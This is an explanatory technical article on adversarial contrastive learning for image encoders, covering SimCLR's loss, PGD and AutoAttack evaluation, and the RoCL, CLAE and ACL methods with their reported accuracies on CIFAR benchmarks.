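# Adversarial contrastive learning: algorithms for robust pretraining without labels

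## Background: contrastive learning, adversarial attacks and how robustness is tested

Adversarial contrastive learning is a family of methods for training an image-recognition network on unlabeled pictures so that it resists deliberate tampering with its input. An attacker can make an ordinary network mistake a truck for a frog by changing each pixel value in a photograph by no more than about 3% of its range, even though a person still sees the same truck. The standard remedy is to train the network on tampered pictures with their correct labels, but this takes a great many labels, which cost money. Unlabeled pictures are nearly free, so since 2020 researchers have been trying to use them to get the same protection.

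This training produces an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. For a particular task, such as sorting pictures into ten classes, users then train a small classifier on top of the encoder with whatever labels they have. If tampering with an image barely changes its representation, a simple classifier inherits much of the encoder's protection. The methods combine two older techniques, contrastive learning and adversarial training.

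### SimCLR and the contrastive loss

Instance discrimination, a form of contrastive learning, treats every image as its own class and trains the network to pick it out among other images after random cropping and recoloring. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the version that most later work starts from.

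For each of the $N$ images in a batch, SimCLR makes two random *views*. It cuts out a piece covering between 8% and 100% of the image, stretches the piece back to full size, flips it half the time, shifts its colors (sometimes to plain gray) and sometimes blurs it. The encoder $f$ turns each view $\tilde{x}$ into a representation $h = f(\tilde{x})$. A *projection head* $g$, a small network with one hidden layer, then turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z = g(h)$. Two views of the same image are *positives* for each other, and views of all the other images are *negatives*. The loss for a positive pair $(i, j)$ is

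$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The index $k$ runs over all $2N$ views in the batch. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 0 when $k = i$ and 1 otherwise, so no view is compared with itself. The denominator therefore contains one positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives. $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The full loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all positive pairs in both orders. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes it as a case of InfoNCE, the more general name.

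For example, with $\tau = 0.5$, one positive at cosine 0.9 and a single negative at cosine 0.1, the exponentials are $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The fraction is $6.05/7.27 \approx 0.83$, and the loss is $-\log 0.83 \approx 0.18$. If the positive and the negative were equally similar, the loss would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the original cosines would give a loss of only 0.0003, so this easy negative would have almost no effect on training and harder negatives would have much more.

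After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. Although the loss is computed on $z$, classifiers trained on $h$ were more than 10 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on $z$. This is probably because the head learns to remove whatever the random alterations change, including information a later task may need. When Chen and colleagues added random rotations to the training, a small network could identify which of four rotations had been applied to an image 67.6% of the time from $h$, but only 25.6% of the time from $z$, which is about chance.

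The choice of alterations matters because different crops of one photograph tend to share a color distribution, so with cropping alone a network can match views by their colors and learn little else. Color distortion blocks that shortcut. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, increasing the distortion from one eighth of the default strength to the full default raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive learning benefits from much stronger augmentation than supervised learning does, and this becomes a problem when attacks are added to the training.

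Those accuracies come from *linear evaluation*, which freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its representations using labels, and uses the classifier's test accuracy as a proxy for the encoder's quality. According to *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), SimCLR and linear evaluation are both still standard reference points.

### The usual pictures and the usual network

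Robust training takes a lot of computation, so most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but divides them into 100 classes, with only 500 training images per class. STL-10 also has ten classes, but its images are 96 by 96 pixels. It has only 5,000 labeled training images and 8,000 test images, plus 100,000 unlabeled ones, so it suits methods that learn without labels.

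The usual encoder is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers. It is small by current standards. ResNet-50 is a deeper version, and a few papers also use wider networks.

### Attacks, and training against them

Without a limit, an attack could replace the picture with another one. The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ sets this limit as the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 the budget is 8, which papers write as 8/255. The attacker can then change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and can change every pixel at once.

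Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to search within that limit. Each step updates the image by

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 8$, four steps in one direction take a pixel from its original value to the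 edge, and the remaining steps refine the pattern.

*Supervised adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch with a few PGD steps and updating the weights on the attacked batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with 7 steps per attack. It reached 87.3% *clean accuracy* (accuracy on unattacked test images) and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images when trained normally, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and the model still misclassified more than half of the attacked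 images.

A widely used variant treats that cost as something to tune. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error on attacked images into two parts: images the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

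$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

The first term asks for correct answers on clean images. The second asks that the class probabilities for the attacked image $x'$ stay close to those for the clean image $x$, whatever those are. Implementations usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the term that way. (The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of $x$. At $x$ itself the two outputs agree, the gradient is zero and PGD has nowhere to go.) The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured the following:

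| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Several contrastive methods reuse this loss when they fine-tune, often with the weight set to 6.

### Why the usual attack needs a label

The PGD update moves an image away from its correct class by raising a loss that depends on the label $y$. This loss can't be computed for an unlabeled image, whose correct class is unknown. The second term of TRADES does not contain $y$, so Zhang and colleagues point out that it can use unlabeled data alongside labeled data. But the term compares the outputs of a classifier, which is not available during pretraining without any labels.

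As an early workaround, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained a network on hand-designed puzzles whose answers are known without labels (which way up an image is, how its shuffled tiles fit together, which patch is missing) and attacked the network's answers. Contrastive pretraining soon replaced the puzzles. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, reached 52.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, compared with 49.83% for pretraining on the missing-patch puzzle.

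The instance-wise attack is designed for contrastive methods, which need their own kind of attack. It makes the encoder mistake one image for another. In the small example above, an attack that swapped the two cosines would raise the loss from 0.18 to 1.78.

### Ordinary contrastive encoders are not robust

SimCLR learns to ignore heavy cropping and recoloring, which change an image far more than 8/255 per pixel, but Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) found that it has almost no adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, the paper that introduced RoCL, they trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, put a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and attacked the combination with PGD at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 91.25%, and accuracy under attack was 0.63%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 57.46% and 0.04%. A ResNet-50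 was no more robust on CIFAR-10, with 92.69% clean accuracy and 0.07% under attack.

Supervised training can leave the same weakness. A ResNet-18 that Kim and colleagues trained with labels but without attacks scored 92.82% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Both kinds of training show the network only images with random changes or no changes. PGD searches for the worst change within the budget, which random sampling in a space of 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors) will almost never find. Training therefore has to include changes close to the worst case for the network to withstand it.

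### PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy

*PGD accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a PGD attack, usually of 20 steps. Labels are known at test time, so the attacker uses the ordinary labeled attack, with full access to the gradients of both the encoder and the classifier. PGD accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack may succeed on images where PGD fails.

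*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines how loose that bound can be. One fault of PGD is its fixed step size, which has to suit the model. Another is its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of that loss shrinks toward zero, and limited numerical precision rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then makes no progress, and the image counts as safe. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant makes it more certain without changing its decisions, so a model can look robust simply because it is overconfident.

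*AutoAttack*, their replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls;
- the same variant on a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

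The new loss in the second attack is called the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, without a target class, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{c \neq y} s_c - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score the classifier gives to class $c$, $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, so overconfidence no longer makes a classifier look more robust than it is. For example, one CIFAR-10 defense kept 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 41.16% against the attack with the new loss.

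*AutoAttack accuracy* counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than using the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. For one model, the two strongest attacks individually left 33.61% and 31.19% accuracy, while all four together left 29.35%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

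The drops varied widely, though. For a network from Mądry's group the figure fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and for TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. The worst CIFAR-10 cases fell by more than 30 points. Plain adversarial training thus loses about three points under the stricter test, and a much larger loss suggests that a defense was hindering the attack more than making the network robust. AutoAttack has since become the common standard for testing defenses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that had scored more than 120 defenses with it.

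### Three ways to put a classifier on the encoder

An encoder on its own classifies nothing, so every robust accuracy in this field also depends on how the researchers added the classifier. There are three common protocols, which ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* defines as follows:

- *Standard linear fine-tuning* (SLF) freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean labeled images.
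- *Adversarial linear fine-tuning* (ALF) also freezes the encoder but trains the linear classifier on attacked images.
- *Adversarial full fine-tuning* (AFF) trains encoder and classifier together on attacked labeled images, starting from the pretrained weights.

Suppose an attack moves the representation from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$. A linear classifier scores class $a$ as $w_a \cdot h$ plus a constant, so the attack changes the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta h$. This change can be small because the encoder keeps $\Delta h$ small, or because the classifier's weight difference $w_a - w_b$ is nearly orthogonal to $\Delta h$.

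SLF trains the classifier only on clean images, so training doesn't penalize it for using the directions in which attacks shift the representation. A good SLF score is therefore the most direct evidence that the encoder itself is stable, but a poor score is harder to interpret. The representation may contain stable features that received little weight because fragile ones work slightly better on clean images.

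ALF corrects for this, since the classifier can learn to rely on the stable features. It shows how much robust information a linear classifier can extract from the encoder, but not how fragile the rest of the representation is, and therefore not how robust a classifier will be if a user trains it in the ordinary way.

AFF changes $\Delta h$ itself, because labels and attacks now reshape the encoder. It usually gives the most robust classifier and answers a practical question, whether the pretrained weights are a good place to start. About the robustness of the encoder as pretraining left it, AFF says very little. The puzzle experiments of Chen, Liu and colleagues make this plain. Their figures for PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50, were:

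| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Missing patch (%) | Rotation (%) | Shuffled tiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, adversarial | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Robust | Partial, standard | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
| Robust | Partial, adversarial | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
| Robust | Full, standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robust | Full, adversarial | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |

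The "partial" setting here is looser than SLF and ALF. It freezes the network's pretrained blocks but trains the later blocks from scratch along with the classifier, so the partial rows are only a rough guide to results under those linear protocols.

Even so, the same rotation encoder scores 18%, 45% or 50% depending on the protocol. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images removes all the robustness. Under full adversarial fine-tuning (AFF), ordinary pretraining without attacks did slightly better than robust pretraining on two of the three puzzles. Chen, Liu and colleagues credit robust pretraining with cutting the fine-tuning time, from 99 epochs (passes through the training data) to 46 for rotation, but ordinary rotation pretraining cut it to 45. Robust accuracy after AFF is therefore weak evidence about an encoder unless it is compared with the accuracy of an ordinary encoder fine-tuned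 in the same way.

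## Attacking an image that has no label: RoCL

Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), developed by Kim and colleagues, uses an instance-wise attack, which needs no label because it targets an image's identity instead of its class. A tiny change to the pixels is harmful if it makes the network match a view to the wrong image, whatever the picture shows. RoCL runs the attack on every batch during pretraining and trains the encoder on the perturbed views.

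### The attack

For each image $x$, RoCL draws two views, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, by random cropping, flipping and recoloring. It then runs PGD on the first view:

$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi\left(t(x)^i + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{t(x)^i}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^i, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big)\right)\right)$$

RoCL changes only the loss in the supervised attack, replacing the classification loss and its label $y$ with the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$. The step size $\alpha$, the sign function and the projection $\Pi$ work as before. The contrastive loss depends on the view under attack, its positive $t'(x)$ and the negatives, so the attack can raise it by making the attacked view less similar to the positive, more similar to a negative, or both.

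In the earlier example with $\tau = 0.5$, the positive had cosine 0.9, the single negative had cosine 0.1, and the loss was 0.18. Suppose an attack moves the positive's cosine to 0.3 and the negative's to 0.7, so that the network represents the attacked view as more similar to the other image than to its own positive. The exponentials become $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$ and $e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, the fraction falls to $1.82/5.88 \approx 0.31$, and the loss rises to about 1.17.

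Kim and colleagues limited the perturbation to 8/255 and took 7 steps of just under 2/255 each. In a batch of 512 images, each attacked view has about a thousand negatives.

RoCL attacks the cropped and recolored view rather than the original photograph, so every new crop produces a new attack and the training examples vary more. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), Fan, Liu and colleagues questioned this choice because attackers at test time alter full images, not crops.

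### The training loss

The attacked view, $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$, then enters training as an extra positive. This needs a contrastive loss that accepts several positives. For an anchor view $a$, a set of positives $P$ and a set of negatives $N$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(a, P, N) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in P} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\tau) + \sum_{n \in N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_n)/\tau)}$$

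With a single positive, this is SimCLR's loss. RoCL minimizes the sum of two such terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x), \{t'(x), t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big)$$

The first term has the clean view as its anchor and pulls both the second view and the attacked view toward it. The second term, which has weight $\lambda = 1/256$, has the attacked view as its anchor and is the same quantity that the attack just increased. After each update of the encoder and the projection head, RoCL generates new attacks on the updated network for the next batch.

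The first term sums its positives inside the logarithm, so one close positive can keep the loss low even when another is distant. Suppose that in the example $t(x)$ has cosine 0.9 with the second view, 0.3 with the attacked view and 0.1 with the negative. The first term is then $-\log(7.87/9.09) \approx 0.14$, which is lower than the 0.18 without any attacked view. Training still pulls the attacked view closer, but only about 30% as hard as it pulls the already close second view. The second term has just one positive, so no closer positive can lower its loss, which is 1.17. But the weight of 1/256 reduces that to 0.005, and the term pulls on the attacked view less than a tenth as hard as the first term does.

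It is therefore surprising how much the choice of positive in the second term matters. In shorter runs of 500 epochs, Kim and colleagues got a PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 36.71% with the second view $t'(x)$, but only 29.97% with $t(x)$, the clean version of the attacked view. They don't explain the difference, but one reason may be that $t(x)$ and its attacked version share the same crop and colors, so matching them teaches the encoder little. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers had already complained that the term seemed important but lacked a justification.

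The same 500-epoch runs tested values of $\lambda$ from 1/16 to 1/512. PGD accuracy ranged from 35.12% to 38.05%, with the best result at 1/256. None of the runs set $\lambda$ to zero, so it isn't clear how much the second term contributes. The 36.71% above matches the result for $\lambda = 1/128$, although the paper says that comparison also used 1/256. Larger batches did not consistently help. PGD accuracy was about 37% with 256 images per batch, 38% with 512 and 35% with 1,024.

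### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main results, Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs, which took 41.7 hours on two graphics cards. They tested it against attacks with the usual per-pixel ($\ell_\infty$) budget and with two other kinds of budget not used in training. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. For both, pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, so an attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 could change twelve pixel values from 0 to 1, or spread the same total over many more.

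| Training | Clean (%) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 (%) | $\ell_2$, 0.25 (%) | $\ell_2$, 0.5 (%) | $\ell_1$, 7.84 (%) | $\ell_1$, 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no attacks | 92.82 | 0.00 | 20.77 | 12.96 | 28.47 | 15.56 |
| SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 15.30 | 2.08 | 41.49 | 25.76 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 66.74 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 62.93 | 53.79 |
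| RoCL, clean linear classifier (SLF) | 83.71 | 40.27 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 79.21 | 76.17 |
| RoCL, attacked linear classifier (ALF) | 80.43 | 47.69 | 68.30 | 66.19 | 77.31 | 75.05 |

With a linear classifier trained on clean images, RoCL reached 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% PGD accuracy, compared with 0.63% for SimCLR under PGD. When Kim and colleagues trained the linear classifier on attacked images instead, PGD accuracy rose to 47.69% and clean accuracy fell to 80.43%. The encoder therefore contained stable features that the clean classifier had not fully used. Fan and colleagues consider this gap of more than seven points in PGD accuracy a weakness, because users get RoCL's full protection only if they also train their own classifiers on attacked images.

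The 47.69% is higher than supervised adversarial training's result and almost equal to that of TRADES, although RoCL's encoder was trained without labels. The ranking changes with the architecture and dataset. With a ResNet-50, RoCL reached 45.33% under the same protocol, below supervised adversarial training (46.76%) and TRADES (53.49%). On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, RoCL did better than both, with 26.27% against 20.09% and 17.94%. Heavy augmentation alone doesn't explain RoCL's results, since TRADES fell from 48.01% to 42.71% on CIFAR-10 when trained with the same augmentation.

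Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered RoCL's accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%, so the test attack was long enough. This does not rule out PGD's other faults. Under AutoAttack, RoCL's accuracy was 26.12% in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) and 23.38% in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

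Full adversarial fine-tuning (AFF) gave mixed results. Starting from RoCL's weights, a ResNet-18 reached 40.77% PGD accuracy after supervised adversarial training and 43.85% after TRADES, both about four points lower than the same training from scratch. With a ResNet-50, the pretrained weights raised PGD accuracy from 46.76% to 50.60% for supervised adversarial training but lowered it by almost eight points for TRADES. Keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning gave the best ResNet-18 result, with 49.66% PGD accuracy and 91.34% clean accuracy. That clean accuracy is hard to believe without a replication. It is about the same as SimCLR's, almost seven points above any other adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the paper's main comparison and three points above the best one in its ablations. A ResNet-50 trained the same way reached only 84.67% clean accuracy.

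### Attacks and pictures that were not in the training

RoCL's results look best on the unfamiliar attacks. It was four to six points more accurate than the two supervised methods under the larger $\ell_2$ attack and more than 20 points ahead under the larger $\ell_1$ attack, but it was behind both under the smaller $\ell_2$ attack. Kim and colleagues write that the exception was the small $\ell_1$ attack, but their table shows it was the small $\ell_2$ one. They conclude that keeping an image's identity stable is a more fundamental defense against attacks in general than training with class labels.

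These figures warrant some caution because the attacks may have been weak. RoCL's accuracy fell by 17 points as the $\ell_2$ budget rose from 0 to 0.25, but by fewer than three more as it rose to 0.5. The effect of a properly working attack would be unlikely to level off so abruptly. The $\ell_1$ attack was probably weak, since it left an undefended supervised network with 28.47% accuracy and SimCLR with 41.49%.

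*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) identified a cause of such weakness. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but the usual $\ell_1$ versions of PGD apply this limit only after applying the budget. Clipping then cancels part of the change and leaves some of the budget unused. Croce and Hein derived the exact projection onto both limits at once and used it to build a stronger attack. Using the same budget of 12, they concluded that earlier papers had overestimated $\ell_1$ robustness. RoCL's $\ell_1$ results also come from PGD, so they are probably too high, and its lead over supervised training may be partly an artifact. The RoCL paper's appendix also reports a Carlini–Wagner attack, which left the model with 77.35% accuracy. PGD had already reduced accuracy to 40.27%, so this weaker attack adds little evidence of robustness.

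Kim and colleagues also tested networks against attacks computed on a different network, as an attacker without access to the target would have to do. Under attacks computed on the supervised adversarially trained network, RoCL had 66.76% accuracy and TRADES had 60.73%. Under attacks computed on the TRADES network, RoCL and the supervised adversarially trained network had nearly the same accuracy, at 77.33% and 77.48%.

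Instance-wise attacks computed on RoCL, without labels, reduced the supervised adversarially trained network's accuracy to 47.25%, close to the 44.50% under PGD with labels and full access to that network. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD to 14.47%, but accuracy under the instance-wise attacks barely changed, at 47.42%. Much of the drop in accuracy under the instance-wise attacks probably comes from something other than the perturbation, perhaps the random cropping of the attacked views.

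RoCL lost more robustness when the dataset changed than when the attack changed. An encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, with a linear classifier trained for CIFAR-10, reached 73.93% clean accuracy but only 18.62% under attack, less than half of the 40.27% achieved by pretraining on CIFAR-10. Transferring from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 gave 45.84% clean accuracy and 15.33% under attack. RoCL still beat the published results of a supervised transfer method that used a larger network, by one to four points.

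### What the attack moves away from

The instance-wise attack pushes a view away from a reference image, which in RoCL is by default the second view, $t'(x)$. Kim and colleagues also tried the original photograph, $x$, which raised clean accuracy from 83.71% to 87.96% but lowered PGD accuracy from 40.27% to 36.6%. At twice the attack budget, PGD accuracy was higher with the original photograph (11.78%) than with the second view (9.55%). Kim and colleagues conclude that RoCL works well with either reference. This is reasonable, but at the usual budget, using the original photograph gives up about four points of robustness for about four points of clean accuracy, much like changing the weight in TRADES.

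The 500-epoch runs also tested a third possible reference, the clean version of the attacked view. With this reference, PGD accuracy fell from 36.71% to 34.93% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on CIFAR-100 (17.56% and 17.42%). A small drop is plausible because the attack starts at or near the point where the view and its reference are identical. At that point their cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is close to zero, so the direction of the first step comes mostly from the negatives. The command that Kim and colleagues published with their code uses the second view for both the attack and the second term of the loss.

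When the attack raised mean squared error instead of the contrastive loss, the trained model was almost as accurate under PGD (40.12%) and more accurate on clean images (88.35%). PGD accuracy was only 21.05% with Manhattan distance and 9.30% with cosine similarity.

### Averaging over random transformations at test time

Kim and colleagues also proposed *transformation-smoothed inference*, a change to how the finished classifier is used. The system makes 30 random copies of an image, each a recolored crop of about half the picture. The encoder processes every copy, and the linear classifier picks a class from their combined representation. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over copies of an image with random noise added. RoCL trains the encoder to place all views of an image close together, so the combined representation should lie near the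 middle of the group, where a small perturbation is less likely to move it across a decision boundary.

The gains were small. Clean accuracy rose from 83.71% to 84.11%, and accuracy against attacks generated on another network rose by 0.1 points at 8/255 and about half a point at 16/255.

An attacker with full access to the network is a harder test, and here random transformations can give a false impression of safety. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient through one random crop, which shows how to change the pixels to fool the classifier on that crop. The classifier then draws new crops, and the change may have no effect on them. The attack fails because its gradients are noisy, even if harmful changes are easy to find by other means. A reviewer of Kim and colleagues' submission raised this concern and asked for a test with *expectation over transformation* (EoT), an attack designed for classifiers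 that use randomness. In each step, EoT averages the gradient over many sampled transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_j(x), y)$$

Directions that raise the loss for only one crop tend to cancel in the average, leaving a direction that raises it for most crops at once. A change in that direction also shifts the combined representation that the smoothed classifier relies on.

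Under this attack, accuracy fell to 33.24%. Kim and colleagues call this still reasonably robust, but it is seven points below the 40.27% that the same encoder achieved under PGD without smoothing. Smoothing therefore has no visible benefit against an attacker who knows about it and may do harm, perhaps because each copy shows only about half of the image.

### CLAE: the same kind of attack for a different purpose

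In the same year, Ho and Vasconcelos also attacked images through the contrastive loss in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020), but they wanted better representations of ordinary images and stated that robustness was not their goal. Contrastive learning benefits from difficult training pairs. Random augmentation produces these only by chance, so their method, CLAE, uses an attack to create them.

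CLAE treats the contrastive loss as a classification loss. In a batch of $B$ images, the network has to assign view $x_i^q$ to class $i$, and the classifier's weights for class $k$ are the representation of a view of image $k$, divided by $\tau$. CLAE attacks the views that supply these weights, with a single step each:

$$x_k^r = x_k^q + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_k^q} \sum_{i=1}^{B} L_{\mathrm{ce}}(x_i^q, i; \mathcal{W}^q)\right)$$

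Here $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for classification, and $\mathcal{W}^q$ is the set of weights computed from the views $x_1^q, \dots, x_B^q$. The sum runs over the whole batch because the weights for image $k$ appear in the denominator of every other image's loss. One attacked view can therefore be a difficult positive for its own image and a difficult negative for all the others, but RoCL's formula counts only the loss of the view under attack. CLAE's attack also starts with each view as its own positive. If the representations have unit length, the similarity between a view and its positive is already at its maximum, so only the negatives determine the direction of the single step.

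Training then minimizes the ordinary contrastive loss plus $\alpha$ times the loss with the attacked views. Ho and Vasconcelos usually set the weight $\alpha$ to 1. The network keeps separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images. These layers rescale the network's internal signals using the signals' mean and variance.

Ho and Vasconcelos added CLAE to SimCLR with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. With a linear classifier on the encoder, they measured these clean accuracies:

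| Images | SimCLR (%) | SimCLR with CLAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.27 | 83.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.79 | 55.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.11 | 41.62 |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 61.7 | 62.4 |

The difference on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs, but the other gains are larger. Encoders pretrained on the 100 ImageNet classes did better with CLAE on seven of eight other image datasets and tied on the eighth. Larger networks benefited more from CLAE. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-101 added up to five points on CIFAR-100 with CLAE, and at most one point without it.

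Luo and colleagues later listed CLAE alongside RoCL as a robust training method. But CLAE's published results cover only clean accuracy, so they provide no evidence that its encoders resist attacks.

RoCL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 7.5 points below SimCLR's, while CLAE matched or slightly exceeded SimCLR. This difference may arise because CLAE normalizes clean and attacked images separately, whereas RoCL processes both with the same layers. The number of attack steps is probably not the main reason, since CLAE's gain on CIFAR-100 shrank only a little when Ho and Vasconcelos replaced their single step with PGD.

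## Clean and attacked views trained side by side: ACL

Jiang and colleagues published Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL) in the same year as RoCL and CLAE. Like RoCL, it aims to train a robust encoder, and it normalizes clean and attacked images separately, as CLAE does. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of adding attacks to SimCLR's pair of views. The best one keeps SimCLR's loss on clean views and adds a second copy of that loss for attacked views.

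### Three ways to attack a pair

SimCLR draws two views, $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$, of every image and pulls their representations together. The three designs differ in which views the encoder trains on:

- *Adversarial-to-adversarial* (A2A) attacks both views, so the encoder never processes a clean image.
- *Adversarial-to-standard* (A2S) attacks one view and leaves the other clean.
- *Dual stream* (DS) uses the clean pair and an attacked copy of the same pair, which makes four views per image.

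In all three, PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the NT-Xent loss. When both views are attacked, each step moves both in the directions that increase their shared loss (ICLR Blogposts). Each view has its own budget of 8/255, so this attack can separate a pair by moving both views, while RoCL's attack moves only one.

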